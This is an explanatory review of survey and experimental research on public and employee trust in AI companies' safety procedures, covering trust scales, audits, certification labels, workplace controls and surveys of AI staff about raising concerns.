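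Pollsters could ask separately about testing before release, monitoring and the decision to stop a launch, rather than about AI companies in general. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes a 2024 survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations. The researchers asked about particular uses of AI in areas such as policing, healthcare and finance, because people's views vary with how an organisation uses it. Until pollsters ask about safety procedures in the same way, it would be a mistake to treat the 74% in the Quinnipiac poll as the share of people who distrust those procedures.

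### How researchers build a trust scale

Academic researchers often combine several questions into one score, partly because a person's answer to a single question can be unstable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,241 Americans some identical questions about AI in early 2026 and again about four months later. The correlations between the earlier and later answers ranged from 0.55 to 0.66, where 1 would mean that people kept the same relative positions. Some respondents had presumably changed their minds, but others may have answered carelessly or had no firm view. Averaging the answers to several questions cancels out some of that noise.

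Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, built such a score for trust in AI companies. They used a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, which included these questions:

- How far do you trust the companies involved in AI systems? People answered on a sliding scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much").
- Do the creators of large language models, such as OpenAI, put safety over profits? People answered "no", "not sure" or "yes", which the researchers coded as 1, 4 and 7.
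- Can the creators of an AI control all its current and future versions? The answers and codes were the same.

A person's score is the average of the three numbers. Suppose someone chooses 3 on the sliding scale, answers "no" to the question about safety over profits and answers "not sure" to the one about control. Their score is (3 + 1 + 4) ÷ 3 = 2.67, below the survey average of 3.34.

A person with quite different views, who chooses 6 on the sliding scale but answers "no" to both other questions, also averages 2.67. This person largely trusts the companies but believes that they put profits first and cannot control what they build. A user could easily answer this way if they take "trusting companies" to mean expecting a chatbot to work properly.

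The coding also treats "not sure" as the midpoint between "yes" and "no", so people with no opinion count as having moderate trust. If a company became better known and half of its "not sure" respondents switched to "yes" and half to "no", its average score would not change.

To check whether the questions belong together, Bullock and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions. In its simplest form,

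α = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *k* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of them. The company scale had an alpha of 0.76, which many researchers would accept. With three questions, that implies an average correlation of about 0.51, so people who gave a trusting answer to one question tended to give trusting answers to the others, with many exceptions.

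A high alpha does not show that the questions measure only one thing. Suppose a survey has six questions, three about a company's honesty and three about its technical skill. Answers correlate at 0.8 within each group and not at all between the groups, so the survey measures two separate opinions. The average correlation across all 15 pairs of questions is 0.32, which gives an alpha of about 0.74, almost as high as the real scale's.

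This matters because the scale covers different kinds of trustworthiness. Whether a company puts safety over profits mostly concerns benevolence, and perhaps integrity, while whether it can control its models concerns ability. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a serious lack of any one quality can destroy trust, but an average lets a good rating on one make up for a bad rating on another. The control question is also very demanding, because someone could have great faith in OpenAI's engineers and still doubt that anybody can control every future version of an AI.

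The scale may partly measure a general tendency to trust institutions. Scores for trust in companies correlated at 0.68 with a single question about trust in governments. Averaging several answers reduces noise, which usually raises correlations. After a rough correction for this, a typical question in the company scale appears to correlate at about 0.56 with trust in governments, slightly more than with the other questions in its own scale. People who trust one large organisation may also trust others, or some respondents may just put every slider in roughly the same place. Bullock and colleagues ran a standard test for such distortions and found no serious problem, though they note that these tests are not definitive.

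The scale is still useful because it covers motives and competence, which a single question about trust does not, and it can show broad differences between groups. But researchers who want to know why someone distrusts a developer should report the answers to each question separately as well. The scale also leaves out the vulnerability in Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, because people can answer all three questions without relying on the company for anything.

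### Who trusts AI companies

People who think AI is dangerous tend to trust AI companies less. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, the correlation between perceived risk and trust in companies was −0.39. People with more exposure to AI, through using it or hearing about it, tended to trust companies more, with a correlation of 0.41.

More recent surveys also link exposure to AI with greater trust. In Anthropic's survey, the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both for work and in their personal lives were more trusting of every institution listed, including AI companies. Laughlin reports that Americans earning at least $100,000 gave AI companies a net score of +11 for using AI responsibly, while those earning under $50,000 gave them −22.

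People who distrust AI companies may avoid their products, which could explain the link between use and trust even if using AI doesn't build trust. Income could also explain part of the link, since wealthier people may have both more reason to use AI at work and more confidence that they will benefit from it. Trends over time also don't fit the idea that use builds trust. Chatbot use in the United States rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, yet average trust in AI brands fell after October 2025. Adults under 30 are also heavier users than older people, but Gottfried and colleagues found that they were more likely to expect AI to have a bad effect on society.

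Bullock and colleagues used regression, which estimates how strongly one factor is associated with another when the others are held constant. They wanted to explain support for regulation, so they treated trust as a possible cause of policy views. Their results therefore can't show what makes people trust AI companies.

The researchers asked about policies to slow down AI development and policies to ban some advanced AI. The table gives the estimates before and after they added perceived risk to the equations. Each number is the change in support, in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in the factor on the left. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average.

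| Factor | Slowing AI, risk left out | Slowing AI, risk included | Banning advanced AI, risk left out | Banning advanced AI, risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (no clear effect) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |

People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI down. An increase of one standard deviation in trust, or about 1.8 points on the scale from 1 to 7, was associated with a drop of about 0.4 points in support. Greater trust in government was associated with more support. Bullock and colleagues suggest that people who trust the companies expect them to adopt good safeguards voluntarily and so see less need for the government to intervene.

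That is plausible, but the survey cannot confirm it. The estimate for trust in companies fell by about half once the equation included perceived risk, and two different explanations would produce the same numbers. Trusting a company may make its technology seem safer, which then reduces support for a slowdown. In that case perceived risk is a mediator, and holding it constant removes part of trust's effect from the estimate. Alternatively, people may first decide that AI is dangerous, and this belief may make them both distrust the companies and want a slowdown. In that case perceived risk is a common cause, and the larger estimate exaggerated the effect of trust.

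Adding more control variables would not settle the matter, because everyone answered all the questions in a single survey. Researchers could follow the same people for several years to see which opinion changes first, though some outside event might still change both. The data are also from mid-2023, before most of the safety frameworks and laws that people might now consider.

### Whom people would trust to oversee AI

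Most Americans want someone other than the companies to set the rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought federal officials should play a major role in setting safety standards. In Britain, LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September 2026 poll by the research company Opinium in which 69% of adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less.

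Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In a May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News and YouGov, two thirds thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure that people use AI appropriately. Yet when the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much.

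These answers are compatible, since people can want AI to be regulated while doubting the regulators they have. Some may have little confidence in regulators because the regulators have done so little, and stricter enforcement might win them over. Others may think officials lack the expertise and always will. The polls do not distinguish between these groups, but the difference matters a great deal for Knowles and Richards's argument that public trust in AI depends on people believing someone competent is enforcing the rules.

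People trust independent experts more than other possible decision-makers. In Anthropic's survey, 43% of Americans trusted these experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% each for the federal government and international bodies and 19% for state and local government. But "independent experts" is a flattering and vague term. It could mean university scientists, government inspectors or auditors paid by the developers, and people might trust these groups very differently if they knew which was meant.

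Support for independent oversight looks weaker when it competes with other measures. Anthropic asked people to choose the three things that would best ensure companies develop AI in humanity's interest. Only 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power, well behind making AI companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%). This is consistent with Quinnipiac's 86%, because people can support independent standards and still think something else matters more. But it suggests that much of the broad support for outside checks is not intense, and that many Americans would put more faith in being able to sue a company.

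When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans in early 2026 which level of government should lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third were not sure.

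## Experiments on what raises public trust in an AI company

Surveys can show who trusts AI companies but rarely what would make people trust them more. A company that pays for outside audits may also be richer, better known and more honest than its competitors, and any of these differences could explain why people trust it. Researchers can separate these influences by inventing companies and randomly assigning what participants read about them.

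### How the experiments work

In a vignette experiment, participants read and rate short descriptions, or vignettes, of invented companies. The researchers vary several features randomly and independently, such as whether outside inspectors check the company and whether it ignores complaints. Because of this randomization, the inspected companies are otherwise much like the rest. If they average 5.1 out of 7 for trust and the others average 4.6, the inspectors account for the 0.5-point difference, apart from sampling error.

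A conjoint experiment works on the same principle but usually shows people two companies side by side and asks them to choose one. They must weigh one feature against another, such as an outside audit against a lower price. Someone who distrusts both companies still has to pick one, so the choice shows which company a person prefers but not how much they trust it.

### Explanations, benevolence and standards

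*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports a vignette experiment conducted in Singapore in February 2024. The researchers recruited 600 participants through Telegram groups and ran the experiment online. The participants' average age was 32, and many were probably students, so they may not represent Singapore's population.

Each invented company had five features, each with three levels, which gives 243 possible companies. That was too many for one person to rate, so the researchers divided them into nine sets of 27. Each participant first rated 13 practice companies, without knowing that these would not count, and then rated one of the sets. The main analysis therefore uses 16,200 ratings, 27 from each of 600 participants.

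The table shows how much each level added to a company's rating, compared with the lowest level of the same feature.

| Feature | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the technology | None | Selective: +0.873 | Full: +1.817 |
| Benevolence | Has no vision of the technology's benefits for society and ignores customer feedback | Has the vision but ignores feedback: +0.689 | Has the vision and uses feedback: +1.524 |
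| Standards | Follows internal standards | Follows national industry standards: +0.473 | Follows international industry standards: +0.619 |
| Training data | A little, from public sources | A lot, from public sources: +0.430 | A little, designed for the task: +0.021 (no clear effect) |
| Reliability | Works in standard conditions | Also works in some complex conditions: +0.123 | Also works in many complex conditions: +0.140 |

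Explaining the technology raised trust the most, and even a partial explanation raised it about half as much as a full one. Participants trusted a company more if its standards came from outside, but it hardly mattered whether those standards were national or international. Technology that could cope with difficult conditions raised trust very little. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people assumed any AI product would be good enough for their own simple needs.

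A company with every feature at its lowest level had an estimated rating of 2.865. Fully explaining its technology would add 1.817 points and following international standards would add 0.619, for a rating of about 5.30 with both. If the other features stayed at their lowest level, a company that explained its technology but wrote its own rules would have an estimated rating of 4.68, about 1.2 points higher than the 3.48 for one that followed international standards but explained nothing.

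The size of that difference is hard to judge because the paper doesn't state the ends of the rating scale. The effect of a full explanation would cover about 30% of the range on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 18% on a scale from 0 to 10.

The sums also need care because the estimates come from a Tobit model, which statisticians use when many ratings may bunch at the ends of a scale. The model assumes that each person has an underlying opinion that can go beyond those ends. For example, someone who has already given a company the top rating may think better of it after reading about its standards, but cannot rate it any higher. The figure of 5.30 is an estimate of this underlying opinion, so the average rating people gave could differ from it, especially for very good or very bad companies.

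Adding up the separate effects also leaves out interactions between features. In a second analysis, companies that combined a full explanation with the highest level of benevolence gained about 0.4 points beyond the sum of the two separate effects. Prissé and colleagues think people are more willing to believe a company's stated good intentions when its actions support them.

The researchers call the first feature "transparency", by which they mean explaining how the technology works. A company could do this without publishing any safety test results, or publish all its results while keeping the design of its models secret. The large effect of explanations is therefore not evidence that system cards or safety frameworks raise trust.

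Participants never read the explanations either. They learned only that the company provided them. Prissé and colleagues suggest that participants expected other people to judge whether the technology was sound. If so, the result fits Knowles and Richards's view that the public mainly needs to know that someone competent has examined a system. The experiment does not test their warning that explanations might reduce trust, because the participants in Singapore did not have to understand any.

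The standards feature relates more closely to safety procedures. A framework that a developer writes for itself can fairly be called "internal standards", and the experiment suggests that people prefer standards from outside. But every invented company had standards of some kind, so the results cannot show whether a company with its own framework earns more trust than one with none.

In the second part of the experiment, participants chose the company they trusted more from each of 20 pairs. Each company had one unusually good or bad feature, and its other features were all at the middle level. Among companies with one good feature, those that fully explained their technology won 72% of their comparisons, those with the highest benevolence won 65%, and those with international standards won 58%.

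Having only internal standards hurt companies more in these comparisons than the ratings would suggest. Companies with this as their one bad feature won 40% of their comparisons, barely more than the 37% for companies that explained nothing. Most participants (56%) even preferred a company with the lowest benevolence to one with only internal standards, although the ratings implied that low benevolence was worse. People may not think much about a company writing its own rules until they see a competitor that follows external ones.

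### Who carries out the audit

In a conjoint experiment with 3,002 people, presented at a political science conference, participants favored companies that carried out audits but valued self-audits less than external ones. Only an abstract is available, and it gives no effect sizes, so a self-audit might earn nearly as much trust as an external audit or almost none.

*A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2023) compared four possible certifiers: a government institution, a non-governmental organisation, a commercial third party such as an auditing firm, and the company itself. The study recruited 404 people to resemble the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each person read about only one certifier, which would test AI systems against international standards, and rated how much they approved of it certifying eight uses of AI in health, safety, finance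 and social services.

On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.79 for the government, 4.47 for the NGO, 4.19 for the commercial third party and 4.17 for the company itself. The government's lead over the commercial third party and the company was statistically significant, although Blösser and Weihrauch had chosen Britain partly because trust in government there was low. The lead was clear for health and safety but not for finance or social services, possibly because people in Britain are used to the government regulating health and safety.

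The tiny gap between certification by a commercial third party and certification by the company itself is more surprising, because only the third party offers any independence. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference. Many may also have thought a firm that sells certificates was no more impartial than a company that certifies itself.

The study's design may also explain this result. Participants who read about only one certifier had nothing to compare it with, so they may not have thought about independence. In a pilot study, 302 people each rated every certifier, and their preference for government and NGOs over profit-making certifiers was stronger. The pilot had a less representative sample and named real organisations as examples, so the comparison is rough. Still, it is consistent with the conference experiment and with the poor results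 for internal standards when people in Singapore compared options side by side.

The British experiment was also too small to show that people approve of self-certification and commercial certification equally. With about 100 people in each group and widely varying answers, the true gap could be nearly half a point in either direction. The researchers also asked about approval of the certifier, and someone might approve of the government certifying AI without trusting the certified company more.

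### Certification labels

A certification label, like the organic label on food, shows that a product has met certain criteria, so people don't have to read an audit report they might not understand. The main experiments on AI labels measure trust in a particular AI system, and that trust may not extend to the company that built it or to the company's other safety procedures.

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, an early study in Switzerland, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, choosing the survey sample to match the Swiss population in age and gender. They used an existing mark, the Digital Trust Label, which a service can earn by passing an audit against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

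Each survey participant picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They rated their trust in both on a scale from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated both again as if each had earned it. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones.

Some of that increase may come from the method. Participants could see that only the label had changed and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. No comparison group rated the systems twice without a label, so the survey cannot show how much ratings would have changed anyway.

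Participants expressed more doubts in interviews than in their ratings. They wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the companies they examined. Some feared that a label could encourage "blind trust" if it omitted the AI's accuracy. Only 2 of the 12 thought the criterion "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected. In the survey, 81% preferred an AI system with a label, but only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns. People who like a label may therefore not know what it certifies.

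de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, dealt with the main weakness of the Swiss survey by deciding at random who saw a label. They ran three experiments with invented AI systems and measured two kinds of trust on scales from 1 to 7. Cognitive trust is confidence in a system's competence, which is close to what Mayer and colleagues call ability. Affective trust covers benevolence and integrity, including whether the system seems to care about the user.

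The first two experiments recruited 128 and 232 people, mostly in Germany, through social media and direct messages. In both, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to sort applications. A simple label raised cognitive trust by 0.95 points in the first experiment and by 2.06 in the second. The results differed this much even though the system and label were the same, so both figures are poor guides to how the wider public would respond.

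The third experiment is more reliable. De Almeida and colleagues recruited 846 people to resemble the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Cognitive trust averaged 5.06 among people who saw a system with a label and 4.27 among those who saw the same system without one. Affective trust averaged 4.69 with the label and 3.75 without it. People who saw the label were also more willing to use the system, and the increases in trust accounted for this difference. Unlike in Switzerland, the label worked about equally well for high-stakes uses, such as sorting job applications, and low-stakes ones, such as recommending music.

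In the second experiment, a longer label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised cognitive trust by a further 0.55 points and affective trust by 0.41. The label showed what the auditors had looked for, but not how well the system had performed on any of the seven requirements. A company could therefore gain trust by listing more criteria without giving people any more evidence about its results.

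A label can also reduce trust in other systems. In the third experiment, all participants then rated a second system, which had no label. People who had just seen a labelled system rated the second one 3.92 on average for cognitive trust, compared with 4.21 among people who had seen no labels. Affective trust showed no clear effect. If this happens in real markets, a careful developer that is not yet certified could lose trust when a competitor is certified. The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory, because the researchers told participants that the second system had not received a label, which companies are unlikely to say in their advertising.

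### Real companies, bad news and weak audits

Many people already have opinions about real AI companies, which they can't have about an invented one. Someone who thinks OpenAI is dishonest may dismiss its explanations or see a new audit as a publicity exercise. The experiments may better predict reactions to less familiar developers. Most Americans have no opinion of Anthropic, for example, so they might respond to its safety procedures much as they would to an invented company's.

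The invented companies also had no history of scandals or broken promises. An outside audit might raise trust especially in a company with such a history, because people want more reassurance, or it might do very little, because they no longer believe anything the company announces. None of these experiments can show which is more likely.

Participants also had no reason to doubt what they read. When a vignette describes an invented company as fully explaining its technology, that is true by definition. In real life, people usually hear such claims from the company itself and may hear the opposite from someone else. In November 2026, for example, a newspaper reader could have learned both that OpenAI was giving outside assessors deep access to its systems and that California was suing it for inadequate safeguards. Researchers could study the effect of such conflicting information by describing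 a real company's audit to all participants and also showing a randomly chosen half a critical news story.

Participants also had nothing to lose if they were wrong, so their ratings did not involve the vulnerability that Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust requires. People might demand better evidence before sending their real medical records to an AI system. On the other hand, a busy person installing an app may not notice a label that participants in an experiment have to read.

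The most serious gap concerns weak audits. In the third label experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had verified the labelled system. The system did not exist, so no one had audited it. It was reasonable for participants to believe this claim, but a careless audit with the same logo and description would have raised their trust just as much. Such trust does not meet Jacovi, Miller and colleagues' test for warranted trust, because people cannot tell from a label alone that an audit has become worse.

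Research on elections suggests that people care how an audit works when someone tells them. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues ran vignette and conjoint experiments with 2,000 Americans. How officials conducted an audit affected confidence in the election much more than what the audit found, unless it found exceptionally large errors. If people judge AI audits similarly, a developer could gain trust by choosing a respected auditor and a careful process, and might lose little trust when that auditor reports a moderately serious problem.

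Americans know far more about elections than about AI testing, and many care which candidate wins, so the comparison between the two may not hold. Researchers could test it by showing every participant the same AI label but varying the description of the audit behind it. Some would read that the auditors only checked the company's paperwork, and others would read that the auditors ran their own tests on the model. If both groups trusted the company equally, developers would have little commercial reason to pay for the more thorough audit.

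## Surveys of employees and the effect of known risks

Employees of an AI company have more to lose than people rating fictional companies, because a serious problem missed by the company's tests could cost them their jobs, savings and reputations. They also see some of the company's rules in practice. Researchers have studied how rules affect trust in ordinary workplaces and how danger relates to trust in nuclear plants, but they know much less about the staff of AI companies, who are unusually hard to survey.

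### How workplace rules affect trust

*How Do Controls Impact Employee Trust in the Employer?* (Weibel, Den Hartog and colleagues, 2016) found that control and trust can go together, although writers on management have often treated strict rules as the opposite of commitment. The study surveyed 582 managers and professional employees in Europe about organisational controls, meaning the ways an employer sets standards for work, checks whether staff meet them and responds if they don't. People who reported more of these controls trusted their employers more.

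Perceptions of procedural fairness and organisational prestige mediated the link. Procedural fairness means that an organisation makes decisions consistently and openly, and hears those affected. Organisational prestige is roughly how highly employees think outsiders regard their employer.

The fairness result is easy to apply to AI. An engineer who sees managers hold every model to the same release criteria has less reason to fear that a favored project will get an exemption. The effect of prestige is more worrying, since staff may trust their company's safety framework partly because outsiders admire it, while outsiders are reassured by what staff tell them, as one forum participant was by Anthropic's employees. Each group would then be relying on the other, possibly without either having checked the tests.

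In interviews, Weibel and colleagues also found that controls can damage trust when they are inconsistent, too rigid, or reward untrustworthy behavior. An AI company could make all three mistakes with a single release rule. It might delay one model over a failed test but launch another with the same result, demand a full safety review for a trivial software fix, or pay testers a bonus when a launch is on time.

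Verburg, Nienaber and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Organizational Control Systems in Employees’ Organizational Trust*, repeated part of this research in Singapore. Business students named employees of professional services firms. Of the 206 employees invited, 105 gave usable answers, and each employee's supervisor separately rated their work. The researchers distinguished three kinds of control. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

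| Kind of control | A typical statement that employees rated from 1 to 5 | Link with trust | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (results) | The organisation monitors how far staff meet their objectives | 0.24 | −0.01 to 0.49 |
| Process (how people work) | The organisation strictly enforces its written rules | 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.53 |
| Normative (values) | The organisation disciplines people who violate its important values | 0.27 | 0.05 to 0.49 |

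A figure of 0.28 means that when two employees' ratings of process control differ by one point, their trust ratings typically differ by 0.28 points, with the other controls and some personal details held constant. The ranges overlap too much for the study to show which kind of control matters most.

Process control is the closest of the three to a safety procedure. Its score combined four statements, of which the statement that the organisation has written rules had the lowest loading, at 0.51. Strict enforcement had a loading of 0.77, and clear procedures for resolving conflict had 0.90. This fits Meyer and Rowan's argument about ceremonial rules, since having a rule seems to matter less than enforcing it. But the statement that people follow the rules had a loading of only 0.58, and with 105 respondents the pattern could be partly due to chance.

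Employees who trusted their company also got better performance ratings from their supervisors and were more likely to help colleagues. Because supervisors supplied those ratings, an employee's good mood on the day of the survey cannot explain the result. Mood could explain some of the link between controls and trust, since the same employee rated both. Verburg and colleagues add that cause and effect may run in both directions, because employees who already trust a company may interpret its rules more generously.

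Their trust scale, like Bullock and colleagues' scale for AI companies, does not measure vulnerability. Employees rated ten statements, including "This organization does things competently" and "Power is not abused in this organization." An employee could agree with all ten and still be unwilling to tell a manager about a safety problem.

A bigger difficulty in applying either study to AI is that most workplace controls restrict employees, while the most important AI safety rules restrict executives. A rule that stops a chief executive from releasing a dangerous model requires little of most engineers, who may welcome it for the same reason that citizens welcome limits on a government. *The role of authority power in explaining procedural fairness effects* (Van Dijke, De Cremer and Mayer, 2010) argues that unfairly applied procedures reduce trust most when the people in charge have a lot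 of power over their subordinates. If this is right, breaking a release rule would reduce trust most at a company where a few executives decide both which models to launch and whose careers advance.

### Danger and trust in nuclear plants and on gas platforms

Nuclear plant workers have to consider whether their employer could cause a disaster, which staff at a professional services firm rarely have to do. Kivimäki and Kalimo (1993), in *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel*, gave 428 plant workers a questionnaire that included questions from earlier surveys of the public. The workers thought nuclear plants were safer, and a serious accident less likely, than the public did. Workers who thought an accident more likely were less committed to their organisation.

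A second paper, *Perceived nuclear risk, organizational commitment, and appraisals of management* by Kivimäki and colleagues (1995), also reports on 428 nuclear workers. Workers who trusted top management more and were more satisfied with it thought the plant was safer. Perceived risk was more closely related to opinions of top management than to opinions of other managers. This makes sense if workers believe that top management controls the maintenance budget and decides when to shut down a reactor. An engineer at an AI company might similarly respect a team leader but judge the danger by their opinion of the executives who approve launches.

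The workers may have been confident because they knew more than the public about how well the plant's safeguards worked. People who fear nuclear power may also avoid jobs in it, and those who build a career in an industry have a reason to believe it is safe. Only the first explanation would make the workers' confidence good evidence that the plant was safe.

Research on offshore gas suggests that surveys should ask about distrust as well as trust. *The role of distrust in offshore safety performance* (Conchie and Donald, 2006) reports a survey of 203 British gas workers about their attitudes to workmates, supervisors, offshore managers, contractors and an operating company. Distrust predicted safety performance better than trust did. Across the industry, attitudes to offshore managers were the best predictor, but on individual installations attitudes to contractors and workmates mattered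 more.

Conchie, Taylor and Charlton (2011) proposed in *Trust and distrust in safety leadership* that trust and distrust grow out of different qualities in a supervisor. If so, measuring one would not fully reveal the other. An AI researcher might trust the testing team because it is skilled, yet distrust it because it once left an awkward result out of a report. A single question about trust would miss that combination. If staff trust the testers but not the executives who receive their results, a question about "the company" would miss that difference too.

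Less trust is not always worse for safety. According to *The functions and development of safety-specific trust and distrust* (2008), some safety professionals assume that trust among colleagues helps, for example by encouraging people to talk openly, and that distrust does harm. But an engineer who doubts a test result may run the test again and find a mistake. If all of a company's staff say they trust its procedures, the procedures may be excellent, or the staff may have stopped checking them.

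### Whether danger reduces trust or trust hides danger

Bullock and colleagues' survey could not determine whether perceived danger makes people distrust AI companies or trust makes the danger seem smaller. The nuclear studies have the same problem. A worker who notices worn valves may conclude that managers are careless, while one who already trusts the managers may assume that someone has inspected the valves. The plant may also be well run, which would make workers both trust its managers and feel safe.

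Researchers often decide what causes what before they analyse their data. Xiao, Liu and Feldman (2017), in *How does trust affect acceptance of a nuclear power plant (NPP)*, surveyed 491 people in the Chinese county that is home to the Qinshan nuclear plant. In their model, trust in the goodwill of those responsible for the plant makes it seem less risky, which makes residents more willing to accept it. *The Effect of Occupational Health Risk Perception on Job Satisfaction* uses another plausible order, in which perceived hazards at work come first and cause stress and changes in commitment to the employer.

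Surveying the same employees twice would help researchers choose between them. They could then estimate two equations, simplified like the earlier ones:

later trust = *p* × earlier trust + *q* × earlier danger

later danger = *r* × earlier danger + *s* × earlier trust

Here "danger" means the danger an employee sees. Suppose two engineers have equal trust in management in January, but one rates the danger of the company's models two points higher. If *q* is −0.3, that engineer's trust in June will typically be 0.6 points lower than the other's. If *s* is close to zero, trust in January barely predicts how much danger people see in June, which suggests that danger affects trust and not the reverse. If both *q* and *s* are clearly negative, the effect may run in both directions, so that staff who lose trust see more danger and then lose more trust.

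This design can still mislead. Some people may be more anxious than others for years, which would affect both of their answers in both surveys. OpenAI staff who learned about the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 may also have revised their views of the danger and of management on the same afternoon, and researchers could not tell from surveys in January and September which view changed first.

Researchers could get a clearer answer from an experiment. They could show some randomly chosen employees the details of a real safety failure, then ask all employees how far they trust management. Any difference between the two groups would show how learning about danger affects trust. Testing whether trust affects employees' sense of danger is harder, because most news that raises trust in management also contains news about danger. If staff read that executives had postponed a launch, they might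 admire the decision but also wonder what was wrong with the model. News unrelated to safety, such as executives admitting a mistake over pay, would make a better test.

Neither design would show whether known risk changes the effect of safety rules on trust (moderation). Verburg and colleagues studied rules without asking about danger, while Kivimäki and colleagues related danger to opinions of managers, not to the plant's rules. A company could study both by introducing a new procedure in stages, starting with randomly chosen teams. For example, it might promise to explain in writing any launch that goes ahead over a tester's objection. If trust then rose by 0.5 points in teams that work on dangerous capabilities and by 0.2 points in teams that work on billing, that would be evidence that staff respond more strongly to a safety rule when they know more about the danger. Mayer and Davis's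 14-month study of an appraisal system shows that researchers can follow employees through such a change.

### Surveys of AI company staff

The most relevant survey comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that promotes protections for AI employees. It developed the survey in 2026 with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. Anyone who works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which reporting channels exist. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

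These questions should reveal more about trust in reporting channels than about trust in testing or monitoring. A researcher may be confident that the biological weapons tests are sound and still be afraid to complain about something else. AIWI also says it will not compare or rank companies. This gives staff one less reason to protect their employer's image, but readers will not learn whether, say, Anthropic's staff trust their reporting channels more than Meta's staff trust theirs.

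AIWI has to keep respondents anonymous while checking that they work for these companies. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. To detect impostors, AIWI controls how people reach the survey, asks about details that only insiders should know, and looks for contradictory answers. It promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Both statements could be true if the promise covers only data that might identify someone. An anxious employee may not want to rely on that interpretation, and the answers of employees with the most to fear are among the most important.

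*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity.

The finding that 82% of "AI workers" kept quiet about a concern is weak evidence about safety procedures. The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so it would include a salesperson who said nothing about an exaggerated product demonstration. "AI workers" could also describe people at thousands of companies that have never trained a large model. At least 82% of respondents must have had a concern, which seems high for a typical workforce and suggests that worried people may have been especially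 likely to answer. The reasons for silence are more useful, because fear of losing equity is a specific problem that a company could fix.

AI companies could easily survey their own staff, since they have everyone's email address. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only xAI's framework mentioned doing so. xAI proposed asking employees to forecast future AI capabilities, not to say whether they trusted the company's safety work. An internal survey could reach far more people than an outside one, but staff might reasonably doubt that it was anonymous, and executives could withhold an embarrassing result.

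Older surveys of AI experts asked about AI's risks and what companies should do about safety. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, according to Fortune (2026). *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports how 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society rated 50 statements about what the companies should do. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted written answers from nearly 4,000 researchers and found that malicious use was among the most common worries, at 10.6%. A researcher could support every recommended safety practice and worry a great deal about misuse without knowing whether OpenAI follows its own rules.

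### Why AI company staff are hard to survey

The employees who know most about a safety procedure are often so few that their survey answers could identify them. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, of whom 60 test models for dangerous capabilities. If six of those 60 joined in the past six months, a response from one of them that gives employer, team and length of service could have come from only six people. Adding gender might narrow it to two or three.

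Pollsters can protect small groups by withholding their results. Mint's *More than half of India's AI workers expect layoffs soon* reports that Blind, an anonymous forum for professionals, surveyed 1,552 workers in India about layoffs and left companies with fewer than ten responses out of its company comparisons. In a survey about AI safety, a similar rule could exclude the whole team that runs the weapons tests, so the published results would come mainly from people who have never seen one.

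Employees' fear of exposure is reasonable. Whistleblowing harmed people's careers in roughly half of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026). Answering an anonymous survey is far less risky than reporting misconduct, but a cautious employee may still be unwilling to risk their career by answering one.

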